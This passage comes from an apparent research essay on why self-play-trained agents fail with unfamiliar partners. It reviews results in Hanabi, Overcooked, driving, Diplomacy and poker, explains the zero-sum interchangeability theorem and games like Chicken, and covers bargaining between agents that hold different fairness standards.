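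Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts, play one game each with an other-play bot and a self-play bot. The self-play bot had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed. With people it averaged 9.15, and 85% of its games ended in three misplayed cards. The other-play bot averaged 15.75 with people and lost 45% of its games that way. It did better than the self-play bot on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three. People's own mistakes must explain some of the self-play bot's drop, but both bots played with the same 20 people. The self-play bot had seemed fairly robust in cross-play, so cross-play scores probably understate how much trouble bots have with unfamiliar partners.

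### Overcooked with human partners

A year before the lever game, Carroll and colleagues tested agents with human partners. In their version of Overcooked, two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, plate it and serve it for 20 points. They recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and split the recordings in half. They used one half to build an imitation model for agents to train with, and the other to build a second model, the proxy human, which stood in for a person in the tests.

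Self-play agents did very well with each other but far worse with the proxy human, where they struggled to match even a model that simply imitated human play. Agents trained with that imitation model did much better with the proxy human, but not as well as agents trained with the proxy human itself, which served as an upper benchmark.

Training with a clumsy human model might help simply because it exposes the agent to messier kitchens, not because it teaches the agent about people. Carroll and colleagues therefore also tested a planner, which recalculates the best joint plan after every move and so always has a sensible action available. Its score also fell with the proxy human, largely because it expected its partner to move optimally and people are slower. When the researchers gave the planner the proxy's actual policy, the score rose. This is the clearest evidence for the harm in premise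 2, although the planner's expectation was built in rather than learned through self-play. A planner that used the slightly inaccurate imitation model instead could get stuck in loops and do much worse, so having a model of people doesn't guarantee improvement.

The effect was weaker with real people. Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people online and assigned each to one type of agent. Agents trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than self-play agents. They led in three of the five kitchens and roughly matched the best alternative in the other two. The researchers suspected that people made up part of the difference by adapting, which the proxy human couldn't do during a game. In one cramped kitchen, self-play agents kept to one route to the serving hatch even when someone stood in the way, and people learned to keep clear.

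They also used each agent's policy to predict what the real players would do. Self-play policies predicted people poorly, which fits the explanation that such agents "expect the other player to be like themselves". The poor predictions show only that people don't behave like the copies. We have to infer from the scores that the agents relied on their partners behaving like copies.

### Wrong expectations or unfamiliar situations

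That inference is less secure than it seemed in 2019. The agents may have failed only because new partners led them into unfamiliar situations. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) distinguished between the two explanations in *OvercookedV2*.

They illustrated the difference with a game in which one player presses any of several buttons to show the other whether an animal is a cat or a dog. Each button lights a numbered bulb, and the animal can always be identified by whether the number is odd or even. The second player could therefore guess correctly whichever button the first pressed. Self-play agents still failed with new partners because each had seen only the bulbs that its own partner lit. Their conventions did not conflict, and an agent that had practised with a randomly acting partner scored perfectly with everyone.

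For Overcooked itself, they trained ten self-play agents and paired them in all combinations. They then trained ten more agents whose practice games began from kitchen states reached when different agents played together. These new agents still practised only with copies of themselves, so they couldn't learn each other's conventions, but they had experienced the kinds of kitchen states that arise with unfamiliar partners.

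In two kitchens, there was almost no gap even under ordinary self-play (259 against 257, and 278 against 278). In Counter Circuit, ordinary agents scored 163 with their own partners and 59 with new ones, and the extra starting states raised the score with new partners to 140. In Forced Coordination, the score with new partners rose from 138 to 193, almost level with self-play. Gessler and colleagues concluded that most of the gap in Overcooked comes from unfamiliar states, and that the game is a poor test of coordination. That conclusion is too strong for Coordination Ring, where cross-play rose from 96 to 198 but self-play also rose, so the gap only narrowed from 118 points to 71.

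*PopGen* (2026) describes such failures in more recent agents. The test partners each did only part of the job. With a partner that filled the pot but never started it cooking, a self-play agent fetched a dish about 22 times per game, never started the pot and served no soup. With partners that plated and served but never fetched an onion, it put no onions in the pot and did almost nothing else. The agent may have been waiting for its partner to do what its copy had always done. It is just as possible that a full, uncooked pot was so rare in training that the fetching reflected no expectation about the partner, and the scores can't distinguish these explanations.

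### OvercookedV2

Gessler and colleagues redesigned the game so that agents couldn't pass the test through wide experience alone. In OvercookedV2, the cooks see only part of the kitchen, their starting positions can vary, and in the new layouts only one cook knows which recipe to make. Delivering the wrong dish can lower the score, even below zero.

The layouts differ in how the informed cook can pass on the recipe. In Grounded Coordination, the cook can press a button that displays it, for a penalty. Test-Time Protocol Formation has no button, but both cooks find out whether each delivery was right, so strangers could work out a code as they go. In Demo Cook, the informed cook can only start cooking, and the other has to infer the recipe from the ingredients. Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents per method in a simple and a harder version of each layout. The average scores for the simple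 versions are below, with self-play first and cross-play second.

| Training | Grounded Coordination | Test-Time Protocol | Demo Cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 | 172 / 36 |
| Self-play with varied starting states | 156 / −17 | 161 / −55 | 170 / 112 |
| Other-play | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 | 149 / 47 |
| Population training | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 | 22 / 1 |

Self-play agents developed private codes, such as leaving a particular ingredient on the middle counter. With a new partner, they stalled or kept delivering the wrong soup. Training from varied starting states helped a good deal in Demo Cook, where agents communicate through the ingredients, but elsewhere they still performed much worse with new partners than with copies of themselves. These failures are much better evidence for premise 2 than those in the original Overcooked, because they persisted even after the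 agents had practiced in many kinds of kitchen state.

Other-play mostly turned heavy losses into scores near zero. Population training had the smallest gap in each of these three layouts, but mainly because its agents scored badly with everyone. Gessler and colleagues used a small population and thought a larger one might do better. In the protocol layouts, no fixed code can work with every stranger, so an agent has to learn its partner's code during the game. None of the four methods produced agents that did this well.

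### Separately trained drivers

In contrast to the results above, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* that agents performed about as well in cross-play as with copies of themselves. They first trained a driving policy to imitate recorded human drivers in one city, then adapted it to another city by self-play in a simulator built from the new city's map. The imitation policy from Boston reached its goal in 42% of test scenes in Singapore, and self-play raised this to around 90%. The researchers trained five policies separately for each pair of cities and tested every policy with every other at 48 saved stages of training. Average success with unfamiliar policies never differed from success with copies by more than half a percentage point.

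One explanation is that roads, rules and physics leave little room for arbitrary conventions. The simulator's map already includes the direction of traffic, so the agents didn't have to invent a convention for which side to keep to. However, before adaptation they could still get it wrong, as when the policy from Singapore kept left in Boston and met an oncoming car head-on. Evidence from other games makes this explanation plausible. The two Overcooked kitchens without a gap probably have few good strategies, as Gessler and colleagues suggested. At the other extreme, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a game in which four agents must each go to a different one of four destinations. There are 24 equally good ways to share these out, and ordinary self-play agents scored 990 together and 77 with strangers.

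Wang and colleagues explained their result differently. All their drivers began from a policy that imitated people, and training penalised them for straying far from it, which kept separate runs close to the same human-like style. The entropy bonus in Hanabi may work in a similar way, since it pulls every run towards random play, a common reference point. If this explanation is right, the drivers were compatible because they shared a starting point, and drivers from two companies that started from different recordings might coordinate less well. A cross-play test among drivers trained from scratch would help to check this. Wang and colleagues did train such drivers, which reached their goals about 99% of the time but drove less like people. However, their cross-play test covered only the drivers with the shared starting point.

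Their data suggest another explanation, which is that the cars seldom interacted. The median test scene had three vehicles and lasted nine seconds. In Singapore, the adapted drivers failed in 7.7% of scenes, mostly because they ran out of time, and fewer than 1% of scenes involved a collision. If a driver's success hardly depends on the other drivers, cross-play results will match self-play results whatever the agents expect of one another.

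The other cars did matter somewhat, since success fell when the researchers replaced them with recordings of human drivers. The researchers attributed the drop to lost conventions about merging and yielding. But a recorded car can't brake in response to other cars, so some of the drop would probably have occurred even if the agent had known the local conventions perfectly.

The driving result therefore limits premise 2 but does not refute it. Self-play agents can do well with unfamiliar partners when the task has few good solutions, when training ties them to a common reference, or when they barely interact. Developers can train agents on a common reference, but this only helps with partners whose makers accept the same one.

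### Partners who want the same thing

All of these failures happened between players with compatible aims. In Hanabi and Overcooked, the players share a score. The cars had separate destinations and competed in a small way over who went first at a narrow junction, but a crash was bad for both drivers. Partners differed mostly in convention and skill. Their values, which matter more for resolve, were the same by design. No partner bluffed or withheld cooperation to get a larger share of the credit. Carroll and colleagues pointed out that a partner's mistake hurts the agent in a cooperative game and helps it in a zero-sum one, so the gaps can't simply be assumed to be the same size in conflicts.

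One of their informal observations resembles a test of resolve. In Coordination Ring the cooks share a circular corridor, and self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would go round it in one particular direction. When a person came the other way, the agent kept bumping into them until the person gave way. The person lost nothing by stepping aside, and both players gained soup. Someone with a reason to stand their ground might not have moved, but nobody in the experiment had such a reason.

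## Why the assumption is safe in zero-sum games and unsafe in others

Self-play agents have beaten the best human players at many competitive games, although they trained only against copies of themselves and people don't play as the copies do. A wrong expectation about the other side therefore doesn't always do harm. Premise 3 is the narrower claim that wrong expectations do harm in games of threat and bargaining. A theorem explains why two-player zero-sum games are different.

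### The guarantee in two-player zero-sum games

Suppose two laboratories separately train agents for the same two-player zero-sum game, and each run ends at a Nash equilibrium. One run produces policy $a$ for the first player and $b$ for the second, and the other produces $c$ and $d$. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, noted that the equilibria of such a game are always interchangeable, so $a$ paired with $d$ is also an equilibrium.

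The proof is short. Let $u(x,y)$ be the first player's payoff when she uses $x$ and her opponent uses $y$. The opponent gets $-u(x,y)$, so he wants $u$ to be as low as possible. Since $a$ is a best response to $b$, she can't gain by switching to $c$, and $u(a,b) \ge u(c,b)$. Since $d$ is a best response to $c$, he can't lower $u$ by switching to $b$, and $u(c,b) \ge u(c,d)$. The same reasoning, starting from the other equilibrium, gives a second chain:

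$$u(a,b) \ge u(c,b) \ge u(c,d), \qquad u(c,d) \ge u(a,d) \ge u(a,b).$$

All four payoffs must therefore be equal, and their common amount, $v$, is the value of the game. She can't get more than $v$ against $d$, and he can't hold her below $v$ when she plays $a$, so neither gains by leaving $(a,d)$. Nash had pointed out a year earlier, in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, that each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, but not necessarily in other games.

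The proof also shows that $u(a,y) \ge v$ for every policy $y$, whether or not it belongs to an equilibrium, so an agent that has learned $a$ gets at least $v$ on average against any opponent.

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to pick each option a third of the time, and no opponent can do better than tie against that on average, as *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) explains. Picking at random is a best response only to an opponent who also picks at random, so the agent's implied model of its opponent is a copy of itself. That model is wrong against someone who always plays rock, but the agent still breaks even on average, though it could have won every game by playing paper. In a two-player zero-sum game, a wrong expectation can make an equilibrium agent miss opportunities, but it can't push the agent's average payoff below $v$.

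Carroll and colleagues pair the small cooperative game, in which a partner's slip turned an expected reward of 8 into 1, with a competitive one. The agent again picks a branch and a person then picks the outcome, but now the person wants the agent's reward to be low. The agent therefore takes the branch that guarantees it at least 3, and if the person slips, it gets 7. The agent wrongly expected perfect play in both games, but the error lowered its reward only in the cooperative one.

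A recent program for Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identity of 40 pieces, comes close to testing this directly. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained the program by self-play, then trained a second network on the resulting games to predict an opponent's hidden pieces. The program's predictions about an unfamiliar opponent are therefore based on what its copies tended to hide in similar positions. It played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, who knew that it would not adapt to him and had time to look for weaknesses. The program won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1, even though its predictions about his pieces may often have been poor.

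*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an even simpler method. Its agent for an online war game trained only against its current self, with no older versions and no human data. The agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder, and it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

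### Trained agents only approximate an equilibrium

The guarantee covers exact equilibria, which training rarely reaches in a large game. If neither player in the trained pair could gain more than $\epsilon$ by switching strategies, then by the same argument the agent still gets at least $v - 2\epsilon$ against anyone. But $\epsilon$ may be large, and self-play scores don't reveal it.

*Territory Paint Wars* (2026) reports on two agents trained against each other in a competitive game. After 8,000 rounds, one of them won 73.5% of its games against an opponent that moved at random, but by round 12,000 it won only 21.6%. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% throughout, so the training scores did not show the collapse. The paper calls this a Nash equilibrium between two narrow specialists. If the game is zero-sum and evenly balanced, that is probably wrong, since an equilibrium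 policy would at least break even against random moves.

Strong agents also have weaknesses that opponents can exploit. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) used self-play without human data to train an agent called DORA for a two-player version of the war game Diplomacy. Top players from a Diplomacy website could practise against it as often as they liked before 26 official games, and DORA still averaged 78% after a correction for luck. The researchers then froze DORA and trained opponents only to beat it. The best of them won 90.5% of its games, or 85.8% when DORA searched for extra moves during play. Opponents trained in a similar way have beaten very strong Go programs. People can also find such weaknesses with enough practice. Brown and Sandholm noted that human players learned to beat the programs that had first defeated top players at the video games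 Dota 2 and StarCraft II.

An opponent usually has to look for these weaknesses, though. DORA's human opponents didn't find enough of them, and neither did Niemeijer in 20 games. A well-trained agent in a two-player zero-sum game is mostly safe against an unfamiliar opponent unless that opponent has studied it.

### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, both get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and both get −10. Going straight has a higher expected payoff than swerving only if the other driver swerves more than 90% of the time.

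Suppose two laboratories each train a population of drivers by self-play, and every driver starts on the left half the time. In the first population, the driver on the left learns to swerve and the driver on the right learns to go straight. The second population learns the reverse. Both arrangements are equilibria. Within either population, a driver gets 1 in half of its meetings and −1 in the other half, averaging 0, and nobody crashes.

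A driver from the first population does badly when paired with one from the second. If the first population's driver is on the left, both swerve and get 0. If it is on the right, both go straight and get −10. Each driver averages −5, even though it plays perfectly by the standard of its own training.

The equilibria aren't interchangeable in Chicken because the drivers' interests are not strictly opposed. In a zero-sum game, anything an opponent does to lower the agent's payoff raises his own by the same amount. In Chicken, if both drivers go straight, the agent gets 11 less than it expected, and the other driver gets 9 less than he would have by swerving. He would have no reason to go straight if he knew what the agent would do, but he expects the agent to swerve. The proof rules out harm from an opponent who knows the agent's policy and pursues his own interest, whereas the harm in Chicken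 comes from an opponent who is as mistaken about the agent as the agent is about him.

In Chicken, a driver who always swerves never gets less than −1, so a safe policy exists. But self-play training pushes the learner away from it, because a learner whose copy always swerves can get 1 by going straight. In a two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, every equilibrium policy also has the best possible worst case, so an agent that reaches equilibrium gets this protection even if its developers didn't train for it specifically.

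Nash gave an example with the same structure in 1951, in which two players get 1 each if their choices match and lose 10 each if they don't. As with the two self-driving taxis, the players don't care which convention they use as long as they share it. Agreeing on a convention is harder in Chicken if one laboratory's driver is always on the left, because that laboratory will prefer the convention that the driver on the right gives way.

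Clifton applied the point to competing AI developers in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (2020). He imagined two teams that each train a population of agents until it settles on an arrangement that looks fair. The two arrangements will probably differ, so agents from the two populations could still do terribly against each other. Repeated play makes this more likely because it adds equilibria. In a game like Chicken, players who meet repeatedly can sustain almost any division of the payoffs that leaves each better off than it could guarantee alone, if each threatens to punish the other for departing from it. An agent therefore can't work out what to do just from knowing that it should play an equilibrium.

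Driving on ordinary roads is a milder mixed-motive game. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drivers from scratch, rewarding them for reaching a destination and penalising them for collisions and leaving the road. The drivers' collision rate was 1.0% among copies of themselves and 2.7% among recordings of human road users. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) had reported a sharp rise in collisions in the same comparison.

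Recorded cars can't react, which must explain some of the increase but not all of it, because drivers trained to stay close to the behavior in 30 hours of human driving had a collision rate of only 1.4% among the same recordings. Cornelisse and colleagues also observed that drivers trained purely by self-play could be aggressive, squeezing through narrow gaps where drivers trained with some human data waited for others to pass. One would expect this from a driver whose copies always made room, though the reward also gave it no reason to be patient.

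### Seven-player Diplomacy

In full Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. A player wins by controlling 18. In the "no-press" version that Bakhtin and colleagues used, players can't talk, and they all reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can support an attack by another player's unit, but only if the two orders match exactly.

In Diplomacy, the seven players' scores always add up to the same total, so the game is formally zero-sum too. But the proof that equilibrium strategies are interchangeable requires exactly two players. With seven, two players can both gain at the expense of a third. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) says that a player almost has to cooperate with others to win, even though only one can win in the end.

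Gray and colleagues had built SearchBot, an agent that learned from 46,148 human games and searched briefly before each move. It averaged a score of 26.6% in 116 anonymous games against people, where an average player gets one seventh, or 14.3%. Bakhtin and colleagues used SearchBot as a stand-in for good human players, along with DipNet, an older and weaker imitation of human play. They also trained a "human-started" agent by self-play. It began with networks trained on human games and kept drawing its candidate moves from human play. The table shows one agent's average score against six copies of another.

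| Lone agent | Six DipNets | Six SearchBots | Six DORAs | Six human-started agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-started agent | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA's training method had produced a superhuman player in the two-player game. In the seven-player game, DORA scored slightly less than an equal share against six SearchBots, yet a lone SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six DORAs. A difference in overall strength doesn't explain both results, because SearchBot should have beaten a weak DORA easily, and a strong DORA should have done well among SearchBots. The best explanation is that each agent plays well among copies of itself and badly among copies of the other.

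A second DORA, trained with a different random seed, supports this. One DORA among six from the other run scored 7.5% in one direction and 3.2% in the other. Being the odd one out isn't always so costly, since the human-started agent scored 36.3% among SearchBots. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that separate runs had probably settled on different equilibria, and that self-play alone may not be enough for superhuman play in the full game. (Later Diplomacy agents that stayed close to human play while training coordinated better with people.)

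These results support premise 3 better than the cooperative games could, because the players were rivals and wrong expectations badly hurt their results. But they don't show that DORA misjudged anyone's resolve. Two players who both want to attack a third can fail because each expects the other to lead the attack, which is the same sort of mismatch as in Hanabi. The seven-player DORA also played only against agents that had learned from people in these tests, not against people themselves.

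### Six-player poker

Six-player poker is an exception. Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus learned its basic strategy entirely from self-play, in eight days on a single server. It then played 10,000 hands of Texas hold'em against professionals, five at a time, each of whom had won more than a million dollars at poker. Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand, with a standard error of 25, which is a high win rate among professionals. In another 10,000 hands, five copies of Pluribus played against one professional at a time and won an average of 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15.

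Brown and Sandholm warned that when more than two players each compute an equilibrium alone, their combined policies may not form an equilibrium. In their example, lemonade sellers choose spots around a ring and want to be as far apart as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but sellers who each pick a spacing separately will rarely end up evenly spaced.

Pluribus had some protection against unfamiliar opponents. When it searched ahead during a hand, it allowed for each player to switch to a version of Pluribus's own strategy that folded, called or raised more often. It therefore didn't rely on opponents being exact copies of itself, but it considered only variations on its own play.

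The structure of poker probably matters more. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, asked which multiplayer games keep some of the two-player guarantee. They defined a player's vulnerability as the most it can lose, compared with its training score, when the other players change their policies. Vulnerability is low if the game is nearly a sum of separate two-player zero-sum games, one for each pair of players, and if the trained policies are also close to equilibrium within each pair. With $n$ players,

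$$\text{vulnerability} \le (n-1)\gamma + 2\delta,$$

where $\delta$ measures how far the payoffs depart from such a sum and $\gamma$ is the most a player could gain by switching within any one pair.

Both conditions matter. In one of their examples, two players attack each other while a third relaxes. This is an equilibrium because no player gains by changing strategy alone. But if both attackers turn on the third player while she is still relaxing, she loses to each of them. She was safe only because they were attacking each other, which she could easily have mistaken for a permanent feature of the game.

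MacQueen and Wright tested an eight-card, three-player poker game. Around the strategies that self-play found, $\delta$ averaged 0.009 and $\gamma$ averaged 0.004, which gives a bound of about 0.026. The losses they measured when separately trained players met were smaller. A toy version of Hanabi gave much higher figures. They conjectured that full Texas hold'em, at least as good players play it, resembles the small poker game, but the full game is too large to check directly. If they are right, that would explain why self-play worked in poker, where players have little use for allies, and failed in Diplomacy, where it is hard to win without one.

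### Mistakes or different equilibria

Researchers have offered two explanations for failures outside two-player zero-sum games. Carroll and colleagues emphasised that people play suboptimally, so an agent that expects perfect play will misjudge them. Clifton replied in a footnote that this explanation is incomplete, because even if both sides play equilibrium strategies, they may have chosen different equilibria, as the two populations of drivers did.

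If the losses come mainly from mistakes, they should shrink as the other player gets better, but if they come from different equilibria, they need not shrink at all. To separate the two causes, an experimenter could first pair an agent with a copy of itself that sometimes moves at random, which adds mistakes but keeps the convention the same. The experimenter could then pair it with an equally skilled agent from another training run, which changes the convention without adding human error.

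Carroll and colleagues' experiment only partly separates the effects. Their benchmark agent had trained with the proxy human itself, yet the pair scored less than two self-play agents did together. That shortfall comes from the proxy's own limitations, which no partner could remove. Self-play agents scored even lower with the proxy, and this further loss must come from the agents, for instance from their wrong expectations. But they could have expected too much skill or the wrong convention, and the scores don't show which.

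The two DORA runs come closer to the second test. Both agents came from the same method and neither had human weaknesses, yet each did badly among copies of the other. The self-play agents in Hanabi fit the same pattern. No human was playing in these games, so human error can't be the whole explanation. Some of the poor results may still come from the agents' own mistakes, since nobody has shown that any of them had reached an exact equilibrium.

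Both explanations are probably true of games with people. For two advanced AI systems facing each other, Clifton's is more worrying, because making both more capable wouldn't necessarily solve the problem.

### Why crises fall on the unsafe side

In a crisis, each side wants the other to back down, but both would rather back down than fight a ruinous war. In a nuclear exchange in 1962, neither Washington nor Moscow could have gained what the other lost. Clifton likewise treated carrying out a threat as the worst outcome for everyone involved. Crises are therefore mixed-motive games, and they usually have at least two equilibria, because either side could give way. The zero-sum guarantee doesn't apply, and an agent that expects the wrong side to give way can bring about the outcome both most want to avoid.

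A strong record in two-player zero-sum games is poor evidence that an agent can handle a crisis. Some parts of a conflict, such as a duel between two aircraft, may be close enough to zero-sum for self-play to work well, but deciding whether to start the duel is not a zero-sum problem.

Training the agent on a zero-sum reward, such as its own payoff minus the opponent's, may not restore the guarantee for its original payoff. In Chicken, this reward would count a crash as 0, because both drivers lose 10. Going straight would then score 2 against a driver who swerves and 0 against one who goes straight, while swerving would score 0 and −2. The agent would learn to go straight every time, whatever it expected the other driver to do.

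## Different values: bargaining between separately trained agents

The two populations of drivers in Chicken crashed because they had learned opposite conventions, and neither convention was fairer than the other. Agents can also fail to agree because they seek a fair deal by different standards of fairness, even if neither is greedy. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, named this problem and tested it on separately trained agents.

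### A game with two fair answers

An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. Stastny and colleagues define a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the players have conflicting preferences. Chicken is a symmetric bargaining problem, so two drivers who can both see the same coin toss could let it decide who swerves. In an asymmetric game, it is less obvious what would be fair.

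Suppose Anna and Ben each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, Anna gets 4 and Ben gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. A welfare function scores each outcome by combining the players' payoffs, so that people can compare outcomes for the group as a whole. Three common ones are

$$w_{\text{util}} = V_1 + V_2, \qquad w_{\text{egal}} = \min(V_1, V_2), \qquad w_{\text{Nash}} = V_1 \times V_2,$$

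where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the amounts by which the players gain compared with no agreement.

| Outcome | Anna | Ben | Sum | Worse-off player | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| They toss a shared coin | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |
| They choose differently | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the payoffs favours Bach, protecting the worse-off player favours Stravinsky, and multiplying the payoffs favours the coin. All three standards are impartial, meaning the score stays the same if the players swap places. Impartiality rules out some demands. If one option gave Anna 15 and Ben 10, and the other gave Anna 1 and Ben 11, no reasonable impartial standard would favour the second, so Ben couldn't defend it as fair. In the concert game, however, Anna and Ben can both defend their positions. If Anna's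 agent insists on Bach and Ben's insists on Stravinsky, both get nothing.

### How separately trained agents did

Stastny and colleagues used two learning algorithms designed to produce cooperation. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) adjusts an agent's policy while allowing for how the other player's learning will respond, and has no explicit standard of fairness. In their version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat, the developer picks a welfare function, and the algorithm trains a pair of cooperative policies to maximise it, plus a punishment policy that keeps the partner's reward as low as possible. During play, the agent compares its partner's actions with what the cooperative policy would have done, and punishes departures that look like defection.

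They tested both algorithms in four environments, two of which have one obvious way to cooperate. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the Coin Game, a player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points, so both do best if they leave each other's coins alone.

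The other two, a repeated concert game and a new version of the Coin Game, were asymmetric bargaining problems. In the new Coin Game, two coins appear at a time. The players can collect the "cooperation coin" only by reaching it together, and it is worth more to one of them. Only the player of the matching colour can take the "disagreement coin". The players earn the highest total by always sharing the cooperation coin. A standard that penalises inequality lets the player who earns less from sharing occasionally take a disagreement coin.

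In the prisoner's dilemma and the original Coin Game, separately trained agents usually cooperated about as well as agents that had trained together. In the bargaining problems, separately trained agents scored slightly lower than agents that had trained together if they had the same standard, and much lower if they had different ones. The figures below are for tit-for-tat agents in the asymmetric Coin Game. A score of 0 means cooperation failed completely, and 1 means the pair did as well as possible by at least one of the two standards.

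| Standards of the two separately trained agents | Score |
|---|---|
| Both maximise the sum | 0.82 |
| Both penalise inequality | 0.95 |
| Different standards, one way round | 0.12 |
| Different standards, seats swapped | 0.92 |

The gap between the last two rows probably arises because only the player who earns less has anything extra to claim. If that player penalises inequality, it takes coins that its partner's standard doesn't allow. If its partner penalises inequality instead, the player never tries to take the extra coins its partner would allow, so they don't conflict. Different values therefore caused conflict here only when one agent took more than the other's standard allowed.

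The results for LOLA make the line between values and conventions less clear. The researchers gave the agents no standard of fairness in the concert game, and some runs settled on Bach and others on Stravinsky. The researchers then sorted the runs by the welfare function each happened to satisfy. An agent can behave as if it held a principle that its developer never chose. Choosing a principle explicitly didn't always work. Some tit-for-tat runs trained to maximise the sum of payoffs in the same game learned the equal outcome instead, and the researchers discarded them.

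### Punishing a partner for being fair

The asymmetric Coin Game result is the closest these experiments come to mirror imaging. Stastny and colleagues found that tit-for-tat agents classified some of their partners' moves as defection and punished them, even though the partners were following an impartial standard of their own. The agents compared their partners' moves with what a cooperative player using the agents' own standard would have done. Heuer's analysts made the same substitution when they asked what they would do if they were running the Indian government. The agents lost the benefits of cooperation because they treated a disagreement about fairness as cheating.

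In the concert game, the agents didn't mistake the other standard for defection, perhaps because a player who goes to the wrong concert gains nothing by it. They still failed, because they had no way to respond to the disagreement.

Punishment can also spread, because a partner that sees no reason for it may count it as defection under its own rule and retaliate. Stastny and colleagues proved that this can become permanent in a class of repeated games. Suppose each agent follows its own standard but switches permanently to the harshest available response once the other departs from that standard. Each of these policies is optimal among agents that share its standard. But when two agents with different standards meet, both end up punishing forever, and from then on neither gets more than it could have secured against an opponent whose only aim was to hurt it.

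### Flexible agents and their weakness

Stastny and colleagues' remedy was to make agents *norm-adaptive*, meaning that they can follow different standards in different circumstances. Their modified tit-for-tat agent has a list of welfare functions it accepts as standards, and it starts with one of them. If its partner seems to be following another standard on the list, the agent picks again from the list instead of punishing. It punishes only behaviour that no standard on the list explains.

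Flexibility helped even when only one agent had it. The pairing that had scored 0.12 rose to 0.69 when the agent that penalised inequality became flexible, and to 0.91 when the agent that maximised the sum did. Two flexible agents also scored 0.91. In the concert game, the agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no standard in common.

But a flexible agent accepts whatever a stubborn partner insists on. If Anna's agent will accept either Bach or Stravinsky and Ben's will accept only Stravinsky, they go to Stravinsky, and Anna gets 2 instead of the 4 she hoped for. Ben's developer therefore has a reason to remove Bach from the list of concerts Ben's agent will accept.

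Suppose a share $q$ of partners are flexible and the rest insist on the other concert. Suppose also that two flexible agents end up at each concert half the time. Anna's agent then averages $4q$ if it insists on Bach and $3q + 2(1-q)$ if it is flexible, so insisting is better when $q$ is above two thirds. The threshold is the same for Ben's agent. If both developers expect more than two thirds of agents to be flexible, both will build agents that insist, and those agents will get nothing when they meet.

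### Partners with hidden preferences

Yu and colleagues also paired agents with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, in the same Overcooked kitchen where an agent had spoiled its partner's tomato soup. Agents trained with three kinds of same-reward population averaged between 15.6 and 23.3 points a game. An agent trained with the researchers' own method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, averaged 277.9.

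For that method, the researchers gave many of the training partners a randomly chosen hidden reward for events such as picking up a particular ingredient, and trained each alongside an agent that pursued the ordinary reward. After removing near-duplicates, they trained the final agent with these partners and some ordinary ones. The agent never trained with the scripted partners used to test it.

They also recruited 60 volunteers across five kitchens. In the tomato kitchen, the new agent correctly added tomatoes to a partly filled pot an average of 1.41 times a game, while agents trained by the other methods never did. When people preferred onions, it scored 340 and the others scored 325 to 344, so learning about other preferences did little to lower its score.

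This is good evidence that variety in conventions and skill doesn't prepare an agent for a partner with different values. But the agent gave up nothing by helping with tomato soup, since both players scored when either soup was served. A partner who wants a larger share of something the agent also wants is a harder case. The method also requires developers to list in advance the events a partner might care about.

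### Language models from different developers

Commercial language models learn largely from human text, and each developer then trains its own models further. Pairing models from different companies can show whether separate training produces agents that bargain badly with each other, though it doesn't test self-play.

Separately trained models differ in how often they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. A developer who tested Claude only with copies of itself wouldn't see what happens when a partner stops cooperating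 in the last round.

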